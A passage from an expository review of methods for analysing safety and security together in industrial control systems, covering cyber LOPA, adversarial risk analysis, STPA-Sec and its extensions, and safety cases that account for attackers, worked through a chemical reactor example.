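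They then suppose that engineers produce a design with a risk reduction factor of 600. A security assessment of this design finds *a* = 0.004 and *b* = 0.03, so the formula now requires a factor of about 650 (the paper prints 643). The engineers have to improve either the reliability or the security and check again. This repeated exchange between the two teams is perhaps the most useful part of the proposal, because it doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

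The required factor is sensitive to small changes in *a*. If *b* stays at 0.0426 and *a* rises from 0.003 to 0.004, the factor rises from about 500 to about 1,400, which is in SIL 3. If *a* reaches about 0.0046, no safety system would be reliable enough. Tantawy and colleagues consider the sensitivity acceptable when attack probabilities are small and the errors in them are around 0.001, but an error of that size matters at their own design point. A penetration test could hardly distinguish a 0.3% chance of success from a 0.46% chance.

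The case study's probabilities for the control system come from the research team's own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database. For example, the chance of an attacker getting full control of the controller's operating system is put at 0.1. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute such numbers and presents the case study as an illustration. It assumes the safety system's attack probabilities outright, and it does not compare the results with incidents at working plants.

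The method also needs the yearly number of attacks, which the case study sets at 0.01. Tantawy and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders attack. For insiders, they suggest starting from the number of employees with access and the hours they work. This treats insider attacks rather like equipment failures, but two plants with equal staff could have very different numbers of employees with a grudge.

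Cyber LOPA therefore corrects the independence assumption but keeps the other two. The weight of 7.6 on *b* is based on a 3.3% chance that an attack on the control system succeeds. If somebody published a flaw that made such attacks succeed every time, the weight would rise to about 230, and the chosen design would fail at any level of reliability.

### Scoring how easy an attack is

Another response is to stop estimating likelihood and instead rate how easy an attack would be, as a TARA does with attack feasibility. Chemali (2021) proposes this for industrial plants in *Méthodologie orientée sûreté de fonctionnement pour la cybersécurité des systèmes de contrôle-commande*, a doctoral thesis on applying safety methods to the security of control systems. Chemali considers likelihood impractical for attacks and sometimes meaningless, and replaces it with a vulnerability score that safety engineers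 could use in methods they already know.

The score depends on things an assessor can inspect, including the network layer an attacker has to reach, the complexity of the attack, the use of cryptography and whether a safety system covers the equipment. The assessor doesn't have to judge who might want to attack. At the reactor, the laptop would presumably score badly because it has direct access to the trip's program.

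An ease score, like the attack ratings in FMVEA, is not a frequency, so a LOPA team can't use it in the multiplication. Chemali tries the score on case studies including a two-tank system, a boiling-water power plant and a network of mobile robots. Such studies show that analysts can calculate the score, but confirming that attackers succeed more often against high-scoring equipment would require records of real attacks.

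### Assuming that the attack happens

A company can also leave out the attack frequency and ask how likely a burst is if somebody does attack. For the intruder with the shared laptop, the answer is 0.01, because only the relief valve remains. If the trip had its own laptop and the intruder could reach only the control computer and the alarm, the trip would still work 99 times in 100. The probability of a burst would be

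0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴,

a hundredfold improvement at any attack frequency. To meet its target, the company could then tolerate one attack in a hundred years instead of the one in 10,000 calculated earlier. Whether attacks are that rare is at least a question that people could discuss sensibly.

This approach needs failure probabilities for the surviving layers, which the company can estimate from its maintenance records, and a list of what an attacker could disable. An incomplete list would make the result too optimistic, and the company could not detect the omission by collecting more pump data. The calculation also does not show whether the company should buy the second laptop before replacing an old pump, because that depends on how often attacks occur.

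Brown and Cox's subtler objection is that the condition "given that it occurs" ignores why the attacker chose a particular day. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An attacker who waits until it is at least 0.5 succeeds 75% of the time and waits two days on average, while one who waits until it is at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and waits ten days on average. The plant is the same in both cases, so its vulnerability depends partly on the attacker's patience.

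At the reactor, an intruder in the control computer may be able to see when technicians bypass the trip to test or patch it. By waiting for a bypass, the intruder raises the probability of a burst from 10⁻⁴ back to 0.01, even with separate laptops. As with the car on the level crossing, analysts should plan for the worst moment, not the average one. Brown and Cox similarly recommend planning for worst-case attacks within an adversary's capabilities, as the US military does, but they give no results showing how well this has worked.

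### Modelling the attacker's choice

In adversarial risk analysis, the attack probability is an output, as the National Research Council committee wanted. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models accidental threats as chance events and attacks as the attacker's decisions. For each set of defences, the defender works out which attack would give the attacker the highest expected utility, and chooses defences with that response in mind. This resembles the two-level optimisation that Cox recommends. In the small example of *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), the attacker does best by attacking an undefended system and leaving a defended one alone, so the defender should defend and can expect no attack.

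The defender has to know the attacker's preferences and beliefs, which is difficult. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) treats both as uncertain. A computer draws possible preferences and beliefs at random from ranges the defender considers plausible, and finds the attacker's best action for each draw. If an action is best in 30% of the draws, its probability is 30%. The defender can replace the perfectly rational attacker with one who does not think strategically, or one who reasons only a few steps ahead.

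Suppose a criminal group is considering disabling the reactor's trip for extortion. The attack costs €50,000 and succeeds with probability 0.3 if the laptop is shared, or 0.05 if the trip has its own laptop. The company considers it equally likely that success is worth any amount from nothing to €1 million to the group. With the shared laptop, the attack pays if success is worth more than about €167,000, so the probability of an attack is 83%. With separate laptops, success would have to be worth more than €1 million, so the probability is zero.

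These figures are invented, and changing one of them alters the result considerably. If success could be worth up to €2 million, the probability of an attack would be 92% with the shared laptop and 50% with separate ones. The attacker's attitude to risk also matters. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis, 2021) compares cautious and risk-seeking attackers in a game against defenders of a network of connected devices. The risk-seeking attackers gained more against a defender who had to commit to one strategy in advance, particularly when the defender was better equipped than they expected. The example and the game show how assumptions affect the outcome, but they do not test whether the models predict real attackers' behaviour.

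The comparison between defences may be more dependable than the probabilities. At the lower limit for what success is worth to the group, separate laptops reduce the chance of a successful attack from 25% to zero, and at the higher limit from 27.5% to 2.5%. An analysis with a fixed attack probability would find only a sixfold reduction, because it would not account for the group deciding that some attacks are no longer worthwhile. All three calculations favour the second laptop, so the company could buy it without trusting any of the attack probabilities.

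## STPA-Sec: starting from losses instead of attackers

A company that distrusts estimates of attack probability can use a hazard analysis that doesn't need them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for safety, starts with the losses a company wants to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to deliberate causes and called the result STPA-Sec. They wanted security analysts to focus less on threats and more on how a system's structure lets it enter states that a threat can exploit.

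### Losses without a failed part

Fault trees and failure tables treat an accident as a chain of failures. STPA instead uses STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents come from inadequate control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when every component works as specified.

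One example in Leveson and Thomas's handbook on the method (2018) is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to switch off its descent engines when it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements left it out. The software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

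In another of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement set off the device. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars. The device, the cars and the ferries had all worked as designed.

An analyst could include either event in a fault tree only after thinking of it, and looking for components that might fail doesn't help much with that. In STPA, the analyst instead looks for ways each controller's model of the process it controls could be wrong, as the lander software's was.

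### From losses to unsafe commands

In the first step, the company lists the losses it will not accept. Leveson lets the list include any loss that matters to stakeholders, such as injury, damaged equipment, pollution, lost production or a damaged reputation. The analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to these losses and turn each one into a constraint. For the reactor, the hazard is that the contents overheat, and the constraint is that they must not overheat. STPA-Sec uses the word "vulnerability" at this point, but the procedure is the same.

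In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. At the reactor, managers set production targets for the operator, the operator gives a target temperature to the control computer, and the computer moves the cooling valve. Temperature readings return to the computer and the operator. The trip is a separate controller that can shut the feed valve. The diagram also includes the maintenance engineer, because the engineer's laptop can reprogram both controllers. The diagram shows functions rather than particular equipment, so the company can draw it before buying anything.

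The third step is to find unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when the process needs it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* works through the example of a chemical reactor in which the catalyst must never be present unless water is flowing through a condenser. The entries for three of the commands are as follows.

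| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | Catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after opening the catalyst valve | Before the valve is fully open |
| Close water valve | – | Catalyst valve is open | Before closing the catalyst valve | – |
| Open catalyst valve | – | Water valve is not open | More than X seconds before opening the water valve | – |

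The engineers have to work out X from the chemistry. All of these entries can occur without either valve failing, and most depend on the position of the other valve. A table that took one component at a time, such as an FMEA, could easily miss them.

In the fourth step, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a correct command might have no effect. The control computer in the running example might leave the cooling valve closed because a drifting sensor shows 80 °C when the contents are much hotter, or it might send the right command to a valve that has seized. STPA-Sec differs from STPA only in this step, where the analysts also ask how an adversary could produce each scenario, for instance by forging the 80 °C reading or blocking the command.

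None of the steps uses a probability, and a hazard counts no matter how rare the conditions are in which it would lead to a loss. The parking aid's false braking on a level crossing, which received only an ASIL A rating in the HARA, would therefore stay on the list of hazards.

### One missing brake command

Leveson demonstrates the last step with the wheel brakes of an aircraft. A brake computer contains an autobrake, which pilots can arm before landing because they may be busy at touchdown. Pilots can also send commands directly to the hydraulic braking system. One hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing. A corresponding unsafe control action is that the armed autobrake gives no brake command while the aircraft rolls along the runway.

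The computer might withhold the command because it wrongly registers the aircraft as still in the air or already stopped. Leveson lists accidental causes of this error, then adds ways an adversary could cause it. The accidental and adversarial causes can be paired by their effect on the computer.

| Wheel-speed feedback | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | The wheels skim over water on the runway and turn too slowly | An adversary forges the reading |
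| Late | A filter delays the signal | An adversary delays it with a denial-of-service attack |
| Missing | The sensor fails | An adversary blocks the signal or cuts off the sensor's power |

In other scenarios the computer sends the command but the brakes do not act on it. A pump may have failed or hydraulic fluid may be leaking. An earlier legitimate command, or one injected by an adversary, may also have put the braking system in an alternate mode that bypasses the computer.

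The method treats the pilots as controllers too. They might leave a faulty brake computer switched on because their written procedures do not tell them to switch it off when it reports a fault. An adversary could send false fault reports so that pilots switch off a working computer, though Leveson gives no deliberate version of this scenario.

Adding the deliberate causes takes little extra work, because the safety engineers have already drawn the diagram and found the unsafe commands. But the security analysis inherits any gaps in their work, so if they overlook an unsafe command, nobody asks how an adversary might cause it.

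### The argument that intent matters little

Leveson argues that intent makes little difference to preventing losses. A chemical plant explosion does the same harm whether it was deliberate or accidental, and investigators may never find out which. Designers can change their own system but have little influence over attackers. They also can't list every attacker, and a company that prepares for a sophisticated one may fall to a much simpler attack that exploits an error in its procedures. The list of unacceptable losses is short, and analysts can trace each later entry in the analysis back to it, which makes gaps easier to notice. Leveson still wants analysts to consider adversaries, but only after they know which functions matter.

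Leveson's main example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The loss was the damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard was that they spun too fast. The constraint was that they must never exceed a maximum speed. The unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at that maximum. One possible reason was that the controller was working from a speed lower than the true one. Here somebody caused the mistake deliberately, but a software error could have had the same effect. Leveson says the most effective controls are the same either way, such as a mechanical limiter that prevents excessive speed or an analogue gauge that shows the true speed.

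Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare this approach to reinforcing the walls of a castle without caring who the enemy is. But how thick the walls should be depends on whether the enemy has cannon. Similarly, STPA-Sec can show that the reactor's cooling command needs protection against forgery, but not whether that protection should withstand a bored employee or a hostile government. To decide that, the company still needs something like the security levels in IEC 62443.

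### When one control serves both purposes

A mechanical limiter works against both accidents and attacks because it responds directly to speed and uses no data that malware could falsify. The reactor's relief valve is similar. An analogue gauge is weaker because somebody has to look at it, believe it rather than the computer screen, and act in time.

The limiter's task is also easy, because excessive speed is always wrong. Braking is harder to control because the right amount depends on the situation. Leveson lists as hazards both too little braking after landing and any braking after the point in a takeoff when continuing is safer than stopping. A mechanical stop cannot distinguish a landing from a takeoff, so a controller has to, using information that an adversary may be able to falsify.

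Suppose the designers make the brake computer reject any wheel-speed reading that falls by more than 5 metres per second within a second (an invented limit). If the aircraft is rolling at 60 metres per second and a glitch makes the reading drop to zero for a tenth of a second, the computer ignores it. The check seems to work well against accidental faults, but an adversary who knows the limit can stay within it by lowering the reading by 3 metres per second every second. If the autobrake is set to slow the aircraft at that rate, it will not apply the brakes, because the aircraft already appears to be slowing as planned. The reading reaches zero after 20 seconds, by which time the aircraft could have covered about a kilometre, unless the pilots notice and brake by hand.

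Attackers can also switch to another hazard. By common accounts, Stuxnet slowed the centrifuges down as well as speeding them up, and an earlier version closed valves to raise the pressure inside them. A speed limiter would not have prevented either. Leveson could fairly reply that a full analysis would include low speed and high pressure as separate hazards with their own constraints. But the defence then depends on the list of hazards being complete, and she accepts that nobody can prove that it is. An omission is also more dangerous under attack, because an attacker can search for a hazard that would otherwise arise only by chance.

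Inspections have a similar weakness. A monthly check that the reactor's alarm is connected is a reasonable control against a technician who forgets to reconnect it, but not against an operator who disconnects it between inspections. The constraint is the same in both cases, but enforcing it against the operator requires unannounced inspections or a device that records every disconnection.

The cause can affect the choice of measure even without an adaptive attacker. Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security*, in criticising SAFE, an analysis method inspired by STPA that goes further in disregarding causes. SAFE sorts wrong inputs into seven categories and considers only their effects on each component, whether a fault or an attack produced them. Liew and colleagues agree that a broken cable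 and an intruder can produce the same corrupted message. But if nobody could realistically tamper with the cable, it may be cheaper to install a more reliable one than to make an old component filter out forged messages.

Leveson's argument therefore seems right about finding unsafe commands but too strong about choosing controls. The analysts can list the ways a missing brake command would cause a loss without knowing who might want the command to go missing. But to decide whether a check is good enough, they have to ask what an attacker who knew about it would do.

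### Guide words for adversaries

The earliest criticism of STPA-Sec based on practical use came from the car industry. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) applied it to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle, which keeps the battery's voltage and current within safe limits. According to Yu et al., the study found that the method gave analysts little guidance on deliberate scenarios, left out data exchanges not directly connected to controlling the process, and could not cover properties such as confidentiality.

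The lack of guidance is fairly easy to correct. STPA already had a general diagram of a control loop, with typical accidental causes marked at each point, such as "feedback delays" beside the sensor. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner added deliberate causes, which Liew and colleagues reproduce, such as a spoofed controller, a replaced sensor, a replayed control input, unauthorised changes to the control algorithm and intentional congestion of the feedback path. At the reactor, someone who reads "replayed control input" might ask whether an intruder could record yesterday's command to close the cooling valve and send it again today. An experienced security analyst might think of this without the prompt, but the safety engineers might not.

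### Information outside the control loop

Confidentiality is harder to add because the theft of the reactor's recipe need not change any command, so it may never appear as an unsafe control action. Yu et al. give the example of a cooling system's command "increase the water flow". In their view, STPA-Sec examines what happens if this command is missing or wrong but neglects the channel that carries it, where somebody might be listening.

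They therefore replace the control structure with a diagram of data flows. For each function that processes data, the analysts ask what happens if the system skips it, performs it in a harmful way or takes too long over it. The test case, which they call a toy example, is a digital key that locks and unlocks a car by smartphone. One function encrypts data before the phone sends it to a server. The phone might skip the encryption but report success, use a forged key, use an algorithm that an attacker has altered, or take so long that the connection times out.

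Yu et al. also analysed the key with ordinary STPA-Sec and compared the results. One STPA-Sec scenario, "smartphone's software is modified maliciously", corresponded to three data-flow scenarios. Conversely, one data-flow scenario could correspond to several in STPA-Sec, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption. The data-flow version shows which function needs protection, while STPA-Sec shows which service would be affected. Yu et al. did not report how many problems only one method found.

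The example also weakens the claim that STPA-Sec overlooks confidentiality. The STPA-Sec analysis of the digital key found that somebody could eavesdrop on the registration and learn the user's password. Both analyses had started from a list of vulnerabilities that included leaked information, and the password was part of the registration command. So STPA-Sec can find a leak if the analysts list leaked information at the start and the data travels with a command. The reactor's production figures, which flow only to the office, would be easier to miss.

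STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues (2017), combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one procedure. It adds a second diagram of the physical devices and connections behind the control structure, and links each constraint to the components where somebody could violate it. Components with many or critical constraints then get a detailed security analysis. At the reactor, the laptop would probably get this analysis, because the constraints on both the cooling valve and the trip depend on it.

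Reviewers disagree about how much this adds. Yu et al. credit STPA-SafeSec with covering security problems that do not affect safety. Liew and colleagues object that it covers threats to availability and integrity but not confidentiality, and that the source of its likelihoods for these threats is unclear. They also find little in the existing STPA-based methods about conflicts between safety and security requirements. Their own proposal tracks such conflicts in matrices and takes its threats from the STRIDE checklist. They demonstrate it on a cloud-based control system for home energy storage.

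STPA also has no way to rank its results, a limitation Yu et al. acknowledge in their version too. A long list of scenarios is of limited use to a company that can afford to fix only ten. According to Liew and colleagues, one research team dealt with this by passing the scenarios for a train's brakes to FMVEA, which rates likelihood and severity. This ranks the scenarios but brings back the attack ratings that STPA-Sec had done without. Gkoktsis and Peters (2024) extend the method in *The Cyber Safe Position*, adding a repeated search for the root causes of unsafe control actions and including resilience alongside safety and security.

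### A Norwegian boat analysed twice

*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) gives concrete figures on what STPA-Sec misses. Its test case is the ReVolt, a 3-metre, 257-kilogram model of a planned autonomous cargo ship. In a 2018 study, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen had applied STPA and then STPA-Sec to the model, starting from losses that included collision, fire, sinking and loss of information. They examined four control actions, which governed the boat's position, speed, course and system access. One unsafe control action was a speed command that reached the boat too late, which could happen if somebody jammed the Wi-Fi connection.

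In the 2019 study, they combined STPA-Sec with five security modelling techniques in turn and recorded which further threats each one revealed.

| Technique | Further threats | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how somebody could abuse a function) | 2 | Data flow and encryption |
| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
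| Business process diagram | 1 | A malicious operator who records keystrokes to learn the boat's movements and cargo |
| Diagram of social interactions | 0 | – |

Torkildson and colleagues recommend the data flow diagram, partly because analysts can derive it directly from the control structure. Their result is useful but rough, since they don't report how many threats STPA-Sec found by itself, and five more could be a small or a large increase. The same people also applied all five techniques to the same boat, so what they learned from one may have influenced what they noticed with the next.

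They then changed the order, starting with a data flow diagram and a security analysis and looking for unsafe control actions afterwards. The new diagram included connections that the earlier one had left out, such as a 4G link. They identified four more groups of messages that needed protection, such as those from the cameras to the controllers, and noted that tampering with any of them could lead to an unsafe control action. They concluded that doing the security analysis first reveals more safety risks.

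The study doesn't quite support this. They compared the new analysis with their own from the year before, so they already knew the boat. They also changed the order and introduced the larger diagram at the same time, and the diagram alone might explain the extra findings. To separate the two effects, one team could have drawn the larger diagram before the safety analysis and another after it. Their recommendation to do security analysis both before and after the safety analysis is still sensible, because it makes the results depend less on what the safety engineers happened to draw. They express all four findings as a need for encrypted messages, although authentication probably matters more for safety, as it did for the trip's temperature readings.

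### The claim of a hundred comparisons

Leveson makes a much stronger claim for the method. In 2020 she wrote that researchers and companies had compared the system-theoretic approach, including its integrated treatment of safety and security, with existing methods about a hundred times, and that it had proved superior every time. Leveson and Thomas had already written in their handbook that STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson doesn't list the hundred comparisons. For some of the earlier ones, the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method.

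The best evidence of this kind would be a blind test, and there has been at least one. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a study for EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, in which analysts applied several methods to a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling system to see which could identify an accident. Leveson and Thomas may be referring to this study when they write that, in some cases where analysts had not been told of a real accident, only STPA found its cause. A blind test is more persuasive than a longer list of scenarios because it checks whether the method finds something that really happened.

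Most of the other comparisons are hard to weigh. The handbook's claim is about safety methods such as fault trees and HAZOP, so it is not direct evidence that STPA-Sec is better than attack trees or a TARA. Workshops devoted to a method tend to attract people who like it, and a team for whom it worked badly has less reason to present there. A higher number of scenarios could mean that STPA finds more important causes or that it divides the same causes more finely, as happened with the smartphone's software and the encryption functions.

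Young and Leveson planned a more direct test for security, a formal comparison between STPA-Sec and red teams, which are groups that try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The red teams were to use established techniques such as attack trees. In early 2014, Young and Leveson expected the comparison to finish that spring. Leveson's 2020 claim may include this comparison, but she doesn't mention it.

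Comparisons by other researchers are less one-sided. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, report that Wei and Madnick applied STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, a method based on misuse cases and sequence diagrams, to over-the-air software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. On the Norwegian boat, four of the five added techniques revealed at least one threat that STPA-Sec had missed. STPA-Sec therefore doesn't find everything the established security methods find, whereas Leveson and Thomas say STPA does find everything the established safety methods find. The boat results don't show that any of the added techniques would have done better alone, since nobody counted what each would have missed without STPA-Sec.

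The lander and the ferry make it plausible that STPA finds software and interaction problems that a search for failed components overlooks. The evidence for STPA-Sec as a security method is much weaker, and comes mostly from small examples analysed by the same people who were proposing an extension. A fairer test would copy the blind study. Researchers would put known weaknesses into the design of a plant like the reactor, give the design to separate teams with different methods and equal time, and count how many each team found.

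## How adversaries were written into safety cases

A hazard analysis such as STPA-Sec lists what could go wrong, and somebody then has to decide whether the plant is safe enough to operate. In several industries, the operator has to support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues listed military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power among these industries, and developers of frontier AI have since begun to write safety cases too. Engineers writing safety cases traditionally assumed that nobody would deliberately interfere with the system. Bloomfield and colleagues went through the outline of an ordinary case claim by claim and worked out what engineers have to change once they drop that assumption.

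### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the trip shuts the feed valve when the contents reach 110 °C". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as records from five years of yearly tests of the trip. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this link a warrant, and it is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious.

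To use the reactor's past test records as evidence that the trip will work in the next emergency, the engineer has to argue that the trip will still contain the same program and that the test resembles an emergency closely enough. If an intruder changes the program the day after a test, the records remain accurate, but the argument no longer holds.

Engineers often draw a case as a tree, in a notation such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation. They divide the top claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, distinguishes a valid argument, which may still lack some evidence, from a sound case. A company can therefore write much of the argument before building the trip and add the evidence later.

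Bloomfield and colleagues describe three ways to justify safety, which engineers can combine. For the trip, they could show that it behaves as required, that it complies with IEC 61508, and that none of its known weaknesses matters. Attackers affect all three, because they add properties to demonstrate, standards to meet and weaknesses to consider.

### The device case of 2013

The worked example outlines a case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. It also fits the reactor's trip quite well. The top claim is that the installed device delivers its service "OK", which might mean that it works, is operable and is safe. The outline then splits this claim into one about the present and one about the future.

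The claim about the present, that the installed trip is adequate, holds if the company bought an adequate trip, technicians configured it correctly and staff know how to use it. The company seldom examines every trip it buys, so it relies on the evaluation of a specimen. It must therefore claim both that the specimen was adequate and that the supplier delivered an equivalent device. The claim about the future covers events such as component failures, which the trip or another system has to detect and handle.

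The main changes are as follows, with examples from the reactor.

| Original claim | Change once attackers are possible | Example at the trip |
|---|---|---|
| The installed device delivers its service | Add a threat model, and claims that the service protects confidential information and does not help attacks on itself or others | An intruder cannot use the trip to reach the control computer |
| It will remain adequate | Cover malicious events as well as benign ones | The company can respond when somebody publishes a flaw |
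| Technicians configured it correctly | Same wording, more detail | A second person checks the trip limit after each laptop session |
| Staff know how to use it | Same wording, more detail | Operators recognise signs of tampering |
| The delivered device is equivalent to the specimen | Same wording, much more scrutiny | The company checks the program in the delivered trip |
| The specimen has the required safety properties | Add security properties | A login does not delay the trip |
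| The specimen's vulnerabilities and hazards have been dealt with | Look beyond the product to its life cycle and the organisations involved | The supplier protects its development computers |
| The design is suitable | Reduce more of the risks of supply, configuration and use | The trip refuses a limit above 110 °C |

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant part of a safety case has to address security explicitly, and that doing so can substantially change the design. They base this partly on how many boxes in their diagram change. But the case they outline is not for a particular device, so the changed boxes show where security affects the argument, not how much work it would cause.

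### Stating who might attack

Safety cases often leave their assumptions about the system's surroundings implicit. Bloomfield and colleagues want the case to state who might attack, with what resources, and which protections it assumes, such as a firewall that another team maintains. This would answer part of Ladkin's objection to the "security environment" in TR 63069, because a reviewer could see which attacks the argument covers.

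In a later paper on smart devices for nuclear plants, Bloomfield and colleagues grade attackers from A to E. Level A covers people without access to the system, such as someone who runs a program that others wrote. Level B covers people who have physical access or unwittingly use a compromised machine. A level C attacker has basic security knowledge and uses existing specialist tools, while a level D attacker is an expert who can customise tools and test attacks on real equipment. A level E attacker can also build large test installations, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders.

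The maintenance engineer who plugs an infected laptop into the reactor's trip system would be at level B, but whoever wrote malware for this make of system is probably at level D. The company therefore has to be careful about claiming that the system withstands level B, because the engineer's mistake can give an expert who is not on site the same access as the engineer.

The scale describes capabilities but does not specify which of them a plant should prepare for. Bloomfield and colleagues expect advice on that to come from government agencies, which have access to threat intelligence. A small chemical company might receive only general advice, which a reviewer without access to the intelligence would find hard to challenge.

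### A future in which attackers improve

The original claim about the future concerns changes that an engineer can mostly anticipate, such as wear. Attackers also learn, and their tools get cheaper, so a protection can weaken even if the plant stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file that reveal whether somebody has altered it. Researchers eventually find ways to defeat older hashes.

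Suppose the trip checks its program with an algorithm that stays trustworthy for 12 years, and the company wants to use the trip for 25. If each successor also lasts 12 years, the company has to replace the algorithm twice. This is simple if the algorithm is in replaceable software, but not if the manufacturer built it into a chip. The later paper therefore uses an "ease of recovery" principle, under which security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. Safety engineers have often preferred designs that are hard to change, because every change to a trip means more testing.

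A company can reduce the problem by using several makes of device, so that one flaw does not affect them all, and by updating them in stages. It may also have to plan for a shorter service life. A safety case that justifies 25 years of operation from wear data alone would be incomplete.

### Whether the delivered device matches the specimen

Even without an attacker, small changes to a digital device make it hard to show that the device sent to the plant is equivalent to the specimen that was evaluated. An attacker makes this harder because they can alter the plant's device even when the evaluation of the specimen is entirely correct.

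Sampling is less useful for finding tampering than for finding manufacturing faults. If the company buys 20 sensors and somebody has tampered with one, a test of five chosen at random has only a 25% chance of including it. A faulty production run would probably affect several sensors, so a sample is more likely to find the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest evaluating the actual devices delivered, but note that this would need cheaper methods of evaluation. A digital signature on the software would help show that nobody replaced it on the way.

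They also suggest buying anonymously, so that suppliers do not know where their devices are going. Suppose the manufacturer sells 1,000 sensors a year and an attacker can tamper with ten. If the attacker knows which 20 are for the reactor, all ten can go there. If not, the chance that the reactor receives even one is about

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

This protects against someone who targets the plant, but not against someone who alters the manufacturer's standard software, because every sensor and the specimen would then contain the same flaw. The claim of equivalence would still be true, but it would provide no assurance against this attack.

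### Confidential information and the case itself

The safety case covers confidentiality for two reasons. The device may hold something valuable, such as the reactor's recipe, or it may reveal information that helps an attacker. The later paper mentions Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. If the trip were visible there, an intruder could learn its make and version and look up its vulnerabilities. The company therefore needs a claim that the trip does not leak information that makes a successful attack unacceptably more likely.

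Details of the supplier's project and development tools can help an attacker in the same way, and so can the safety case. Johnson and Kelly (2019) point out in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that certification requires a transparent argument, which shows attackers where the system is weak. At the reactor, a candid safety case would record that the relief valve is the only protection left once an intruder controls the laptop. The company has good reason not to publish that information, although the regulator needs it.

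### Evidence that somebody has interfered with

The most unusual change concerns the evidence that development tools can be trusted. Safety standards already require engineers to justify this trust, because a tool can introduce an error or fail to report one. Bloomfield and colleagues add the possibility that someone has deliberately made a tool insert harmful code or withhold its findings.

Suppose the trip's developers use a tool that searches software for errors. To check the tool, they plant 100 errors in a trial program, and it finds 90. A second, unrelated tool also finds 90. If their misses are independent, the two together should miss only about one error in 100.

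Suppose an attacker has altered the first tool so that it never reports one particular back door in the trip's program. The trial would still give 90 out of 100, because nobody planted that back door for the trial. The first tool will miss the back door, and the second will miss it with a probability of at least 10%. If the attacker has been able to test the back door against the second tool, that probability could be close to 100%. The trial measures how well a tool finds errors that nobody has reason to hide, so even a better score would not show how well the tool finds a back door that an attacker has hidden.

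For the device case, Bloomfield and colleagues propose mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The later paper explicitly requires the case to include a claim that its evidence is trustworthy. Engineers may have to divide this claim by organisation and consider tampering, false findings and omitted findings.

This can lead to a regress, because somebody could also falsify an audit report on the tool supplier. In practice, the company can look for evidence that an attacker would have to corrupt separately. At the reactor, it might have another firm analyse the program with different tools, and then compare the program in the delivered trip with the one that firm analysed. Neither paper gives a rule for deciding how much separate evidence is enough.

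### Which claims a new vulnerability invalidates

Bloomfield and colleagues say their method is for systems that already have a safety case. Engineers write the existing case as claims, arguments and evidence, review how security affects each claim, look for security controls that could support it, and check how those controls affect the design. They repeat the process as the design changes. This differs from work in aviation that tried to develop an integrated approach from scratch.

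One approach matches claims to controls from a US government catalogue. For the claim that technicians configured the device correctly, the controls include account management, separation of duties and restrictions on who may make changes. This is an efficient way to support a claim and show compliance together. It is weaker as evidence that the device is secure, because a control may be present and still not stop the attackers in the threat model.

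A retrofit saves money because much of the old evidence remains usable. But the company has to know which parts of the safety case depend on the absence of a known vulnerability. If, after the case is complete, somebody publishes a way to load a program into the trip without a password, those parts may no longer hold.

| Part of the case | Status in June |
|---|---|
| The hardware's dangerous undetected failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | Unchanged |
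| The trip worked in its last five tests | Still true, but the company must check that nobody has changed the program since |
| The delivered trip is equivalent to the specimen | Still true, since both have the flaw |
| Technicians configured the trip correctly | The old settings may no longer be adequate |
| The specimen's vulnerabilities have been dealt with | False until the company takes countermeasures |
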